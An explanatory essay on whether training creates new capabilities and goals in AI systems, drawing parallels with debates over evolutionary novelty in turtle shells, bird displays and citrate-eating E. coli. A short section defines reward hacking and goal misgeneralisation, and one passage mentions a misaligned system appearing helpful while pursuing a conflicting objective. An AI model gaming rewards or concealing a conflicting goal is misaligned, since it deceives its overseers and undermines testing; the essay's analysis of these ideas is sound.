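# Whether training and search produce new goals and capabilities, or variations on old ones

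## What does it mean to say that training produced something new?

Modern artificial intelligence systems acquire most of their behaviour through training, an automatic process that adjusts a program until its outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes the behaviour down in advance, and trained systems regularly do things their designers did not foresee. An unexpected behaviour may be a rare version of something the system could always do, or it may depend on an ability, or serve a goal, that did not exist before. Researchers disagree about which of these happens, partly because they use different comparisons to decide what counts as "new".

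For example, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started with no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. In some games it gave up its queen, the most powerful piece, for less valuable pieces and went on to win.

### How training and search work

AlphaZero and today's language models are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for a given input. Training usually starts from random weights. The network produces an output, a formula measures the error (the "loss"), and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

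The standard training algorithm is gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes, and η is the step size. This formula doesn't describe the skill that should result. Each step starts from the current weights, so the result of a round of training depends heavily on the network it starts with.

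The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages in which developers train language models. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model. Developers then refine it. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of medical images. Reinforcement learning instead rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

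Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a good answer, whereas reinforcement learning only scores answers the model produces. For example, a chess program must play a queen sacrifice before a reward for winning can reinforce it.

In search, a program generates many candidate solutions, evaluates them and keeps the best. Unlike training, search alone doesn't change any weights. A chess engine searches when it looks ahead through possible moves and replies. A language model can also be part of a search, if it writes a hundred answers and a checker picks out a correct one. AlphaZero combined search with training. By looking ahead, it found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and training then shifted the network towards those moves.

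### Capabilities and goals

A capability is what a system can do when someone prompts or trains it to try. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They add that evaluating such a claim requires first choosing a set of test questions, a condition for success and the background conditions, such as how words are sampled from the model. For the chess program, a tester might collect a hundred positions in which giving up the queen wins, allow a minute per move, and count a success whenever the program plays the sacrifice and wins the game.

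The word "reliably" matters because a program can find a good move by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task. Below a tiny value ε, success is effectively impossible. Above a higher value δ, the model has the capability, and its successes are not lucky guesses. The choice of δ is a convention, so two researchers who see the same success rate can disagree about whether the model has the capability.

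A system's repertoire consists of the behaviours it already produces often enough for feasible sampling to reveal them. What counts as feasible depends on the sampling budget. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so no finite number of failures proves that p is zero. If the model succeeds on average once per thousand attempts, a tester who samples 64 answers has about a 94% chance of seeing no success, and needs roughly 3,000 samples to bring that chance down to 5%.

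Elicitation means bringing out a capability that a system already has, by prompting, sampling or light training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, from absent ones, which need explicit training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing only the first two tokens (words or fragments of words) of a base model's response can bring its performance close to that of its counterpart after reinforcement learning. Two tokens can hardly contain the reasoning, so in those cases most of it must have been in the base model already. The boundary between latent and absent capabilities is less clear when the intervention is itself training, because there is no agreed limit on how much training counts as "light".

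A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards across varied circumstances. Researchers dispute whether the system must also represent that outcome internally. Goals are harder to observe than capabilities because many goals can lead to the same behaviour. A chess program that wins every game is capable of winning, but it may be steering towards victory, checkmate in particular, or the kind of position that used to precede a win.

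Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate this difficulty with a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimises some quantity predicts its behaviour well. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering is as good as any other strategy, so behaviour no longer distinguishes a mouse that seeks cheese from one that does not. Looking inside the system still leaves the problem of choosing between a goal and a slightly more specific version of it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness.

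That conclusion is stronger than most claims about goals require. A tester with two particular hypotheses can often build a situation in which the two predict different behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a classic version from animal research, called reward devaluation, in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. The rat shows evidence of a goal if it soon stops running to the old place, and of a habit if it keeps running there. A chess tester could change the rules so that losing the queen forfeits the game. If a program that takes the rules as an input stopped sacrificing its queen, that would be evidence that it steers towards winning.

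*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a more capable system whose objective conflicts with what its developers intend may still look helpful, because helpful behaviour serves that objective. It describes the current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal.

### Three things training can do to a behaviour

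Training can make an existing behaviour more frequent, combine existing skills into a new behaviour, or build a skill that was absent. Suppose a chess program finds a sound queen sacrifice in one suitable position out of a thousand. If training raises the rate to one in two, it has amplified an existing behaviour. Another program may never sacrifice its queen, although it can compare the values of pieces, recognise an exposed king and calculate a sequence of forced moves. It needs to combine these skills. A third program can only count pieces and cannot judge long-term pressure on the opponent, so training must build that judgement before the program can rate the sacrifice above keeping the queen.

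In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) uses two tests to classify models before reinforcement learning begins. The first checks whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second checks whether it can carry out each step when the tester supplies the intermediate state and names the operation. A model that passes both is ready for amplification. If it can do the steps but never completes the solution, the obstacle is composition, and if it fails both, it probably lacks at least one skill. Qu argues that the question "does RL create new capabilities?" has no answer until someone specifies the state of the base model.

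Qu tested the scheme on three small language models with an artificial task. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. Operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 48213 becomes 78213. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first trained copies of each model on different material, then put every copy through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions.

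Copies that had learned F alone solved nothing before or after reinforcement learning. Copies that had learned both operations separately performed each almost perfectly, yet solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. In two of the three models, both from the Qwen family, these copies still solved nothing after reinforcement learning, because a reward cannot strengthen a combination that never occurs. When Qu added 100 worked examples of combined operations, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45%.

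Some copies of the model, trained on G only within 300 combined examples, used G correctly in some complete solutions but failed almost every test of G by itself. This complicates the classification, because testing skills one at a time could make a skill seem absent when the model can use it in context. Qu also acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the separate skills improves predictions over measuring only complete solutions. The task is also far simpler than mathematics or programming.

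Variation is a change in how often, or in what form, behaviours already in the system's repertoire appear, so amplification counts as variation. Novelty is a trait, capability or goal that does not derive from a counterpart in the earlier system, and the clearest case is building a part that the system lacked. People disagree about composition, because the whole has no counterpart in the earlier system even though all its parts do. Biologists face the same difficulty when evolution assembles a structure from older ones.

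### New compared with what?

A claim of novelty also needs a baseline, and the queen sacrifice comes out differently against each of the usual ones.

The random initial network is the least demanding baseline. AlphaZero began with random weights, so everything it knew about good play arose in training. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* examined the network at successive stages of training and found that it developed representations closely related to human chess concepts. Whether a behaviour counts as new still depends on how it is described. A player that moves at random constantly gives away its queen, so training added only the ability to do so soundly. Nearly every trained skill is new against this baseline, so the comparison is of little use for distinguishing between skills.

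In most of the debate about language models, the comparison is with the base model instead. AlphaZero had no base model in this sense, because it never trained on human games. For a program that first imitated human games and then improved through self-play, the comparison would be with the network at the end of the imitation stage. If that network already sacrificed its queen occasionally, self-play may only have amplified the tendency.

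Comparing a move with the training data gives yet another answer about whether it is new. A network may not learn every move in its data, and it can produce moves that no example contained. AlphaZero's data consisted of its own games, so the sacrifice entered the data only once the program had played it.

When people speak of discovery, they usually mean something new to human knowledge. The basic idea of a queen sacrifice is not new in this sense, since chess players have long admired such sacrifices. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) analyses a game in which AlphaZero, playing White, gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop and then continued to develop its pieces. Earlier, it had moved a bishop to g5, provoked a pawn move, and retreated the bishop to e3, which created the weakness that made the sacrifice work. The paper treats such play, which goes against common human principles,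 as a hint of knowledge beyond what humans have. It is only a hint, because a departure from a rule of thumb may reflect only a better judgement of when the rule fails.

Finally, a behavior can be new relative to what the designers expected. MIT Technology Review reported that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke of "seemingly crazy sacrifices" by AlphaZero. This kind of surprise depends on what the observers knew and can disappear without any change in the system. The common term "emergent capabilities" also refers to expectations, since Bengio and colleagues define them as capabilities that arise unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict. Such a capability may or may not be new relative to the earlier model.

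### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation

AI safety researchers use three terms that carry different claims of novelty.

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A chess program that earns points for captured pieces might delay checkmate to capture more of them. Calling a reward hack new means calling its method new, though the system may already have been able to use that method.

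Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. If a chess program's practice opponents always lost after it sacrificed its queen, the program might learn to pursue the sacrifice itself, and skilfully arrange it even against opponents who can refute it. The claim of novelty here is about the goal, which differs from the one the designers intended but may match a tendency the earlier model already had.

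A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for actions according to an objective represented inside it. A chess network would be one if it compared lines of play internally, without an external search program, and chose among them by such an objective. This is the most demanding of the three, because it implies that training produced both a search mechanism and an objective to guide it.

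### Why the answer matters for testing

Developers and regulators want to know what a system may do before it can do harm. Thorough testing of an earlier model can reveal what a later one may do if the training in between only makes existing behaviors more or less likely, but it can miss capabilities or goals that the training creates. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, so this difference matters more than it used to.

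Qu's test of the third model, a version of Google's Gemma, gave a misleading result. The copy that had learned F and G separately failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but after reinforcement learning it succeeded on about 48% of its attempts. Qu then found that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce. The ability had looked absent because the test sampled a different set of problems, and a developer who relied on that test would have had no warning of the later improvement.

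## How do biologists tell a new trait from a variation on an old one?

Natural selection explains how a trait spreads. If turtles with darker shells survive better and pass on their colour, dark shells become more common. It is less clear whether selection also explains where the shell itself came from, because selection can only favour a trait that some organisms already have. *Identifying Behavioral Novelty* (Brown, 2013) calls this the origination problem.

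Microevolution is change within a population, such as a shift in the proportion of dark shells. Macroevolution covers larger patterns, including the origin of major groups and the structures that distinguish them. The modern synthesis, which combined Darwin's ideas with genetics in the mid-twentieth century, treats macroevolution as microevolution added up over long periods. It assumes that mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) supply variation without favouring any direction, and that traits change in small steps. Brown notes that its founders meant these assumptions as simplifications and allowed for exceptions.

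The main critics work in evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how changes in the growth of organisms produce changes in their form. They argue that development makes some variants far more likely than others, and that structures such as feathers and limbs look discontinuous with earlier structures. A single mutation with a large effect is unlikely to explain such a jump. It would usually be harmful, and even a helpful one would start in a single animal, which might die by accident before it bred.

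Development could make such jumps more likely to succeed. Peterson and Müller (2016), in *Phenotypic Novelty in EvoDevo*, mention a goat born without forelegs whose skeleton and muscles changed as it moved about on its hind legs. Pigliucci (2008), in *What, if Anything, Is an Evolutionary Novelty?*, argues that if a lasting environmental cause produces a change like this in many animals at once, later mutations can make it hereditary. The trait then need not begin with one lucky individual. He concedes that biologists have given little serious attention to whether walking on two legs ever evolved this way.

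Many population geneticists think the theory needs no addition. Hoekstra and Coyne, and separately Lynch, argued in 2007 that ordinary mutation and recombination can account for the origin of new forms. In Brown's summary of their reply, a small genetic change can have a large effect by acting through a network of other genes, or by combining with earlier mutations that had built up without any effect of their own.

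RNA, a molecule made of a string of four kinds of chemical units, provides a simple case. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, considers a string 100 units long. Each unit has three possible replacements, so 300 other strings are one mutation away. Many of them fold into the same shape as the original, but some fold into a very different one. A series of mutations that don't change the shape can therefore produce a string that needs only one more ordinary mutation to fold into a new shape.

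The RNA case supports one of the population geneticists' points, that a jump in form doesn't require a special kind of mutation. Erwin doubts that this extends to whole animals, whose form also depends on their cells, mechanical forces and the environment. Brown leaves the dispute open and argues that settling it requires a clearer idea of which traits need explaining.

### Competing definitions

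The most common definition of novelty depends on homology. Two traits are homologous if both descend from the same ancestral trait, as the human arm and the whale's flipper do. Müller and Wagner proposed in 1991 that a novelty is a structure with no homologue in the ancestral species and no counterpart elsewhere in the same organism. The second condition rules out repeated parts, such as an extra vertebra in the spine.

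In 1963 Ernst Mayr, a founder of the modern synthesis, proposed a different definition, in which a new structure or property is a novelty if it allows a new function that opens up a new "adaptive zone", or roughly a new way of life. Arthur's definition of 2000 is much broader and covers any derived feature that distinguishes a group from its ancestors. Pigliucci objects that it would count even the most trivial change as a novelty. Pigliucci's own definition covers new traits or behaviours, or new combinations of old ones, provided that they perform a new function in the ecology of the lineage.

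These definitions give different results for some of the bones in the mammalian ear, which evolved from bones in the jaws of reptiles. The ear bones are not new on Müller and Wagner's definition, because the jaw bones are their homologues, but they are new on Pigliucci's, because old parts took on a new function. Mayr's definition gives no clear answer. Pigliucci reads it as requiring a link to an adaptive radiation, in which a group diversifies into many ways of life, and mammals did not radiate until the dinosaurs had died out. So biologists can agree on the whole history of these bones and still disagree about whether they are a novelty. The jaws of African cichlid fish are the reverse case, because they clearly played a part in that group's radiation but are variations on a jaw that already existed.

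Brown divides the definitions into three groups. Character-based definitions compare a trait with earlier traits, and include those of Müller and Wagner, Arthur and Pigliucci. Process-based definitions depend on how the trait arose. Hallgrímsson and colleagues, for example, count a trait as novel only if its lineage moved from one adaptive peak to another and overcame a developmental constraint on the way. An adaptive peak is a combination of traits that is fitter than any slightly different combination. Prospective definitions depend on what the trait makes possible later. They include Mayr's definition and those that require a novelty to open up new kinds of variation.

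Prospective definitions are hard to apply because they require a biologist to know what would have happened without the trait. They can also exclude striking changes. *Approaches to Macroevolution* gives the examples of flamingos and anteaters, which depart dramatically from the ancestral form but have not diversified much. It adds that some diversifications have no recognisable novelty behind them. Brigandt and Love point out in *Conceptualizing Evolutionary Novelty* that, under Rice's prospective definition, a trait can become a novelty without changing, if a change in the environment makes variation in it heritable enough for selection to act on.

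Critics say process-based definitions fail to pick out the discontinuities that evo-devo researchers set out to explain. Most character-based definitions rely on homology, which is itself a disputed concept. Brown nevertheless adopts the character-based definition of a new trait as one with no homologue. This definition is among the oldest and by far the most common in evo-devo, and biologists already have methods for finding homologues.

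### How to look for a homologue

In 1952 Adolf Remane set out three criteria for recognising homology, and biologists treat any one of them as sufficient.

Position is where a part sits in the body's overall plan. The bones of a whale's flipper differ in size and shape from those of a human arm, but they are arranged the same way, so an anatomist can match them one by one.

Special qualities are distinctive details that serve no function. Two species may evolve the same feature separately because it is useful, but that doesn't explain why they would share a useless detail. In vertebrate eyes, the retina's blood supply lies between the retina and the incoming light. This arrangement has no functional importance, and the eyes of octopuses and insects lack it. Biologists take it as evidence that all vertebrate eyes have a common origin.

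Biologists can use intermediate forms to establish homology even where the other criteria fail. Whales have a pair of small bones near the rear of the skeleton that look little like legs. Fossils and comparisons with living relatives such as the hippopotamus reveal a series of forms linking these bones to the hind limbs of other mammals.

To identify a novelty, researchers apply these criteria in reverse. They search ancestors and close relatives for a part in the same position, for shared special qualities and for intermediate forms, and they classify the trait as novel if they find none of these. They may have failed to find a homologue only because the right fossil hasn't been discovered, so one positive result can overturn the classification.

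### The turtle shell

In 2008, Pigliucci listed the turtle shell among the most frequently cited examples of novelty. He said the modern synthesis could explain differences in colour and shape among shells, but not how reptiles without shells gave rise to reptiles with them.

In the same year, Li and colleagues described *Odontochelys*, a turtle about 220 million years old. According to Hall and Kerney (2011), in *Levels of Biological Organization and the Origin of Novelty*, it had the lower half of the shell but only two bony elements of the upper half. The ribs of living turtles enclose the shoulder girdle, unlike those of other land vertebrates, but Li and colleagues concluded that the ribs of *Odontochelys* did not. Similarly, embryos of the Chinese soft-shelled turtle start with the ordinary arrangement, and their rib growth departs from the usual pattern only later.

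Reisz and Head interpreted the fossil differently. Leatherback and soft-shelled turtles have reduced upper shells although their ancestors had full ones, and the same could be true of *Odontochelys*. If so, the fossil would show how a turtle can lose part of its shell, and would be poor evidence of how turtles acquired it. Hall and Kerney gave more weight to the agreement between fossil and embryo, and concluded that the claim of novelty no longer held. Brown likewise reports that biologists no longer regard the shell as a novelty.

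The digits of land vertebrates had a similar history. Hall still regarded wrists, ankles and digits as new in 2007. By 2011, scans of the fossil fish *Panderichthys* had revealed small bones at the end of its fin that could be precursors of digits, and he and Kerney withdrew the claim.

A structure with a precursor did not come from nothing, but some of the steps towards it may still have been large. Brown points out that turtles may still have evolved through jumps, though shorter ones than biologists once supposed. Whether a structure counts as new also depends on the strict definition of novelty. Erwin defines novelty as the appearance of a new character, a part of the body that can vary on its own, rather than a new state of an existing character. The feather was a new character, and the many kinds of feather are its states. Peterson and Müller likewise accept a part that became distinct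 gradually, if it did so by varying in a direction that was not possible before. A shell built from ribs might count as new under either definition.

Some traits are still candidates for novelty in the strict sense. Theißen and Schulz (2026) argue in *Another Story of O* that the ovule, the structure that becomes a seed, is one of them. Ferns and horsetails, the closest living relatives of seed plants, have counterparts to some parts of the ovule but not to the whole. Researchers have also found no genes in seedless plants that are closely related to the ones that give the ovule its identity. However, Theißen and Schulz acknowledge that the fossil record does not yet show in detail how ovules arose. The fossil record of the turtle shell's origin was similarly incomplete before 2008.

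### New at one level, old at another

Vertebrates, insects and octopuses all have eyes, but anatomists find no series of eyes that connects the three. Judging by anatomy, each kind of eye arose as a new trait in its own lineage. Yet the gene *Pax6*, which all three lineages inherited from a common ancestor, helps control the development of all these eyes. The eyes are therefore new structures, even though a central part of the machinery that builds them is old.

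An old structure can also come to be built partly by new means. Biologists regard the segmented bodies of insects as homologous because insects descend from a segmented ancestor, but the genes and processes that form the segments vary considerably between species.

Brown concludes that no level has priority, and that anyone claiming homology or novelty has to specify whether they mean in genes, development, anatomy or behaviour. Brigandt and Love observe that structures that look new always have precursors at some lower level, such as tissues, cells or patterns of gene activity. If a precursor at any level ruled out novelty, hardly any trait would be novel.

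Hall and Kerney looked for novelty in genes. Most of the mechanisms they considered reuse existing genes. A cell may use an old gene in a new place, or a gene may be duplicated, and the spare copy can take on a different function. Only lateral gene transfer, in which an organism acquires genes from another species, brings in genetic information with no homologous precursor in the organism's own lineage. A worm that feeds on cotton roots acquired its ability to digest plant material this way.

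Peterson and Müller also note that genes can arise from stretches of DNA that previously coded for nothing. In one study of fruit flies, 11.9% of the new genes had this origin. Such a gene has no ancestral gene, although the DNA it arose from has an ancestor, so even among genes the answer depends on whether a biologist counts the gene or the stretch of DNA as the unit.

### Applying the criteria to behaviour

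Animals inherit some behaviours reliably enough to reveal ancestry, even though behaviour has no skeleton to compare. In 1965, Van Tets used the displays of pelicans and their relatives to draw up a family tree, which molecular evidence has largely confirmed.

In 1992 the ethologist John Wenzel proposed behavioural versions of Remane's criteria. Position becomes an action's place in a sequence. For example, two species of cichlid fish wag their tails at the same point in courtship. Special qualities become complex and arbitrary details, such as those in bird displays or spider webs. The criterion of intermediates still applies but is harder to use, because it is often unclear what a halfway stage between two behaviours would be. Brown uses these criteria to test for novelty, as evo-devo biologists had done with Remane's. A behaviour is new if it meets none of them when a biologist compares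 it with the behaviour of ancestors or close relatives.

Her main example is the courtship of birds of paradise, which Scholes analysed in 2008. He divided each species' display into elements by function and order, then compared the sequences across species. An element counted as new if it had a new function or position. Suppose the ancestral display consists of searching for mates, sampling the females present and soliciting one of them. If a later species adds a defensive display before the solicitation, that element is new because nothing in the old sequence had that function. Scholes concluded that the variety of displays in these birds came from new elements as well as from changes to old ones.

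Brown also counts it as a novelty if the bird samples the females again after the solicitation, because the sampling then occurs at a new point in the sequence. This is more doubtful, because under her general rule a behaviour is novel only if it fails every test of homology, and the second round of sampling would probably share its arbitrary details with the first. It is more like the extra vertebra than a new organ.

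The method also depends on how finely the observer divides the display. An added flap of the wings is a variation if the whole dance counts as one element, but it is new if each movement counts as one. Anatomists can look for joints and gaps between bones, but a dance has no such obvious divisions. Brown suggests testing a way of dividing displays by classifying the resulting elements as homologous or not, building a family tree from the results, and comparing it with a tree based on genes and anatomy. A close match would suggest that the divisions follow real units of inheritance, but it would not establish how different a movement must be to count as new.

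Blue tits that learned to open milk bottles show that novelty can be a matter of degree. Researchers often cite these birds as innovators. The bottles were certainly new to them, but they opened them with the movements they ordinarily use to peck open parcels of food. Whether bottle-opening has a new function depends on whether the observer describes that function as opening milk bottles or getting at food.

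Learning is a more serious problem for Brown's criteria, which are easier to apply to largely innate behaviours such as courtship displays. Chimpanzee groups differ so much in their habits that there is often no behaviour typical of the species to use as a baseline. A chimpanzee may do something its parents never did because it copied an unrelated neighbour, and several chimpanzees may solve a problem in the same way because they learn in similar ways, even though none of them inherited the solution. Brown accepts that her criteria may therefore apply to only a small range of behaviours.

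### Novelty and innovation

Under Mayr's definition, a trait was new only if it had ecological consequences. Erwin separates newness from its consequences. He calls the origin of a new character "novelty", and says "innovation" occurs when a novelty becomes so important that removing the organisms that have it would noticeably change the network of ecological relationships around them.

Erwin's main example is grasses, which arose and split into their major groups at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread. Sediments from the period contain phytoliths, tiny bodies of silica that are unique to grasses, so the delay is not just a gap in the evidence. The plants were present but had little effect on their surroundings. In Nautilus' *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, an interview about his book *The Origins of the New*, Erwin compares the difference between appearing and having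 an effect to the difference between an invention, which someone can patent, and an innovation, which makes money. Many patents never earn anything, and others make money only decades later.

The interview also covers potentiation, in which earlier changes make a later trait possible without yet producing it. One example is distal enhancers, stretches of DNA that can switch on a gene from far away, letting one gene work in many parts of the body. Erwin says that animals have had them for 600 million years, but that sponges, jellyfish and corals don't use them, while insects and vertebrates use them constantly. He thinks nobody could have identified them as potentiating before the later traits appeared. Researchers can sometimes test for potentiation afterward, as they did with laboratory bacteria that evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

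Theißen and Schulz question whether it is useful to distinguish novelty from innovation, and suspect that in many cases nobody can do so clearly. Importance does come in degrees, and Erwin's test doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count as noticeable. But a biologist might still want both words, because explaining how grasses evolved would not explain why they later covered the plains.

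### Does biology need a single definition?

Brigandt and Love argue that the concept of novelty is mainly useful for marking out a set of related problems, and that sorting traits into novel and not novel is secondary. To explain the origin of the limb, for example, biologists have to establish which animals had which bones and when, how genes and tissues form those bones in an embryo, and what advantage the intermediate stages offered. Each definition of novelty focuses on some of these questions, so a developmental biologist can define it by the absence of a homologue and a palaeontologist by ecological impact without either being wrong.

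Brown relies on this argument to defend her criteria. If the idea of novelty serves to guide research, wrongly calling a trait new does little harm. The search for a homologue of the turtle shell ended the claim that the shell was new, but it was still productive because it tested whether evolution had made the jump that evo-devo researchers proposed.

Moczek (2022) is less satisfied, complaining that the definitions are ambiguous, that the boundary between homology and novelty has become harder to state, and that the definitions have failed to provide a framework for inquiry. The last complaint challenges Brigandt and Love's defense of the definitions as guides to inquiry. Their tolerance of different definitions is reasonable while biologists are choosing what to study, but it is less helpful when two biologists disagree about whether a particular trait is new, because they may just be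 using different definitions without saying so.

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, makes this dependence part of the definition. He adapts a scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues, in which an observer describes an evolving system using a model whose concepts come from a wider set called a meta-model. How new something is depends on how much of the description must change to account for it.

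An exploratory novelty fits the existing model. For example, if a model of a vertebrate already includes the number of vertebrae, a species with a different number changes only that value. An expansive novelty requires a change to the model but no new concepts, as when an organism makes a chemical that its metabolism had never used before. A transformational novelty requires a concept that the meta-model lacked, and Taylor's possible examples include winged flight and vision. Banzhaf and colleagues had called the three kinds variation, innovation and emergence. Taylor renamed them partly because other researchers use "innovation" and "emergence" in so many ways. His scheme differs from Erwin's distinction because ecological success plays no part in it.

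Taylor calls his examples "potential" ones because another observer could classify them differently. Winged flight is transformational for an observer whose concepts cover only movement on land, but it could be merely expansive for one who starts with a general concept of locomotion. The wing flap example has the same problem, but Taylor requires the observer to set out the description in advance.

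Taylor also disagrees with Banzhaf and colleagues about when the observer should update the model and meta-model. They compare each novelty with the current model, so once flight has evolved and the concept has entered the meta-model, a second origin of flight no longer counts as transformational. Taylor keeps the observer's original model and meta-model, so the second origin counts as much as the first. He argues that such a change matters because of the range of further forms it makes possible, and that each origin opens up such a range.

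## How can a claim of novelty be tested, in bacteria and in trained networks?

Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria to see whether a change would happen again, which they can't do with the origin of the turtle shell. Bacteria multiply several times a day and survive freezing, so a laboratory can store a population at many points in its history and later restart its evolution from any of them. In one such experiment, a population of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, began to feed on a substance that the species normally can't use. Biologists agree on most of the facts but dispute whether the ability was new. Researchers can adapt the experiments from that dispute to neural networks.

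### Twelve populations and one exception

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations from a single strain of *E. coli*. They live in flasks of liquid with a little glucose as food. Each day his team moves a hundredth of every population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. The team freezes a sample every 500 generations.

The liquid also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. A trace of citrate helps the bacteria absorb iron, but the flasks hold far more than that. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton et al., 2018) traces the excess to a 1950 recipe, whose designers wanted citrate because it made penicillin deadlier in an unrelated procedure. Later laboratories kept the recipe. *E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and *The Evolution of a Key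 Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) calls this inability a defining trait of the species. The flasks therefore held a large supply of food that none of the bacteria could use.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, described how bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to grow on citrate in air. A few cells could do this after about 31,000 generations, or some 15 years. Their descendants outnumbered the other cells after 33,000 generations, and the population grew several-fold.

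Lenski's group considered two explanations. The ability to use citrate might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Or earlier mutations in this population might have made the ability easier to evolve, which is called potentiation. The group tried to measure how often the ancestral strain mutated to use citrate, but saw no such mutants. They could therefore set only an upper bound on the rate of 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, or less than one mutant in about 2.8 trillion cell divisions.

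A bound that low fits both explanations, so Blount replayed the population's evolution from the frozen samples. If citrate use required only a single rare mutation, early and late samples should produce citrate users equally often. He restarted evolution from 270 clones, each grown from a single cell, in what National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes as three separate replays. Thirteen clones produced citrate users, and all thirteen came from generation 20,000 or later. So the population's history mattered, although most of the late clones also produced none.

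### What changed in the DNA

Blount, Barrick and colleagues, in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), sequenced 29 clones to find the mutations behind citrate use. *E. coli* has always had a gene, *citT*, for a transporter that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for another compound, succinate, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. In the citrate users, a duplication of 2,933 base pairs had placed a copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene. A promoter is a piece of DNA that switches a gene on, and this one is active when oxygen is present. The gene and the promoter both existed before the duplication, but no ancestor had them in this arrangement.

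The 2012 study divides the trait's history into potentiation, actualisation and refinement. The duplication was the actualising step, which made the trait appear. To check this, the team inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into a clone from the same lineage that could not use citrate. The clone could then use citrate, but only barely. Its growth on citrate began more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and in the main experiment the next transfer comes after 24 hours. The team also collected 13 descendants of a citrate user that could no longer use citrate themselves, and all of them had lost the duplication.

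Further mutations refined the trait and made it useful. Later cells carried more copies of the arrangement, up to nine, and a clone grew strongly on citrate when the team gave it many copies at once. Another important mutation switched on a gene called *dctA*, which encodes a transporter that recovers the succinate the cell releases.

Potentiation was harder to identify because the mutations responsible had no visible effect of their own. Blount and colleagues put the many-copy version into the ancestor and into one clone from each of three lineages that had coexisted in the flask. All four grew on citrate, but only the clone from the lineage that had evolved the trait grew well. The others started late and grew erratically, so the new arrangement worked better in cells with the right earlier mutations.

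The team also considered whether an earlier mutation had merely made this particular duplication more likely. If so, the replays should have produced the same duplication repeatedly. The team examined 19 citrate users from the replays. All had mutations affecting *citT*, but the mutations varied and included duplications with other boundaries, insertions of mobile DNA, an inversion and a deletion.

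Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues later identified one potentiating mutation in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015). The mutation was in *gltA*, the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase, and arose before the ability to use citrate. It helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of their growth on glucose, and helped keep the first, weak citrate users from dying out. Once the bacteria could use citrate efficiently, the same mutation became harmful, and further mutations cut the enzyme's activity below its original level.

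### Forty-six mutants in a matter of weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the 15-year wait was due more to the experimental conditions than to the bacteria. In Lenski's experiment, cells that can't use citrate still grow on glucose every day. Van Hofwegen and colleagues instead used direct selection, creating conditions where only the desired mutant can grow. In some flasks citrate was the only food. In others they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, then left the bacteria for a week, rather than a day, before transferring them.

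They obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first growth on citrate took as few as 12 generations, and efficient growth took fewer than 100. Lenski's own strain produced citrate users in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks. Generation counts are slightly misleading here, because the cells spent most of each week too short of food to divide, but the change still took weeks rather than 15 years.

The team ran the same experiments on bacteria with the *citT* gene deleted, and none grew on citrate. The four mutants whose genomes they sequenced had extra copies of *citT* and *dctA*, and most also had a new promoter for *citT*. These were the same kinds of changes as in Lenski's flask. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait was rare only because of the experimental conditions and that no new gene function had evolved.

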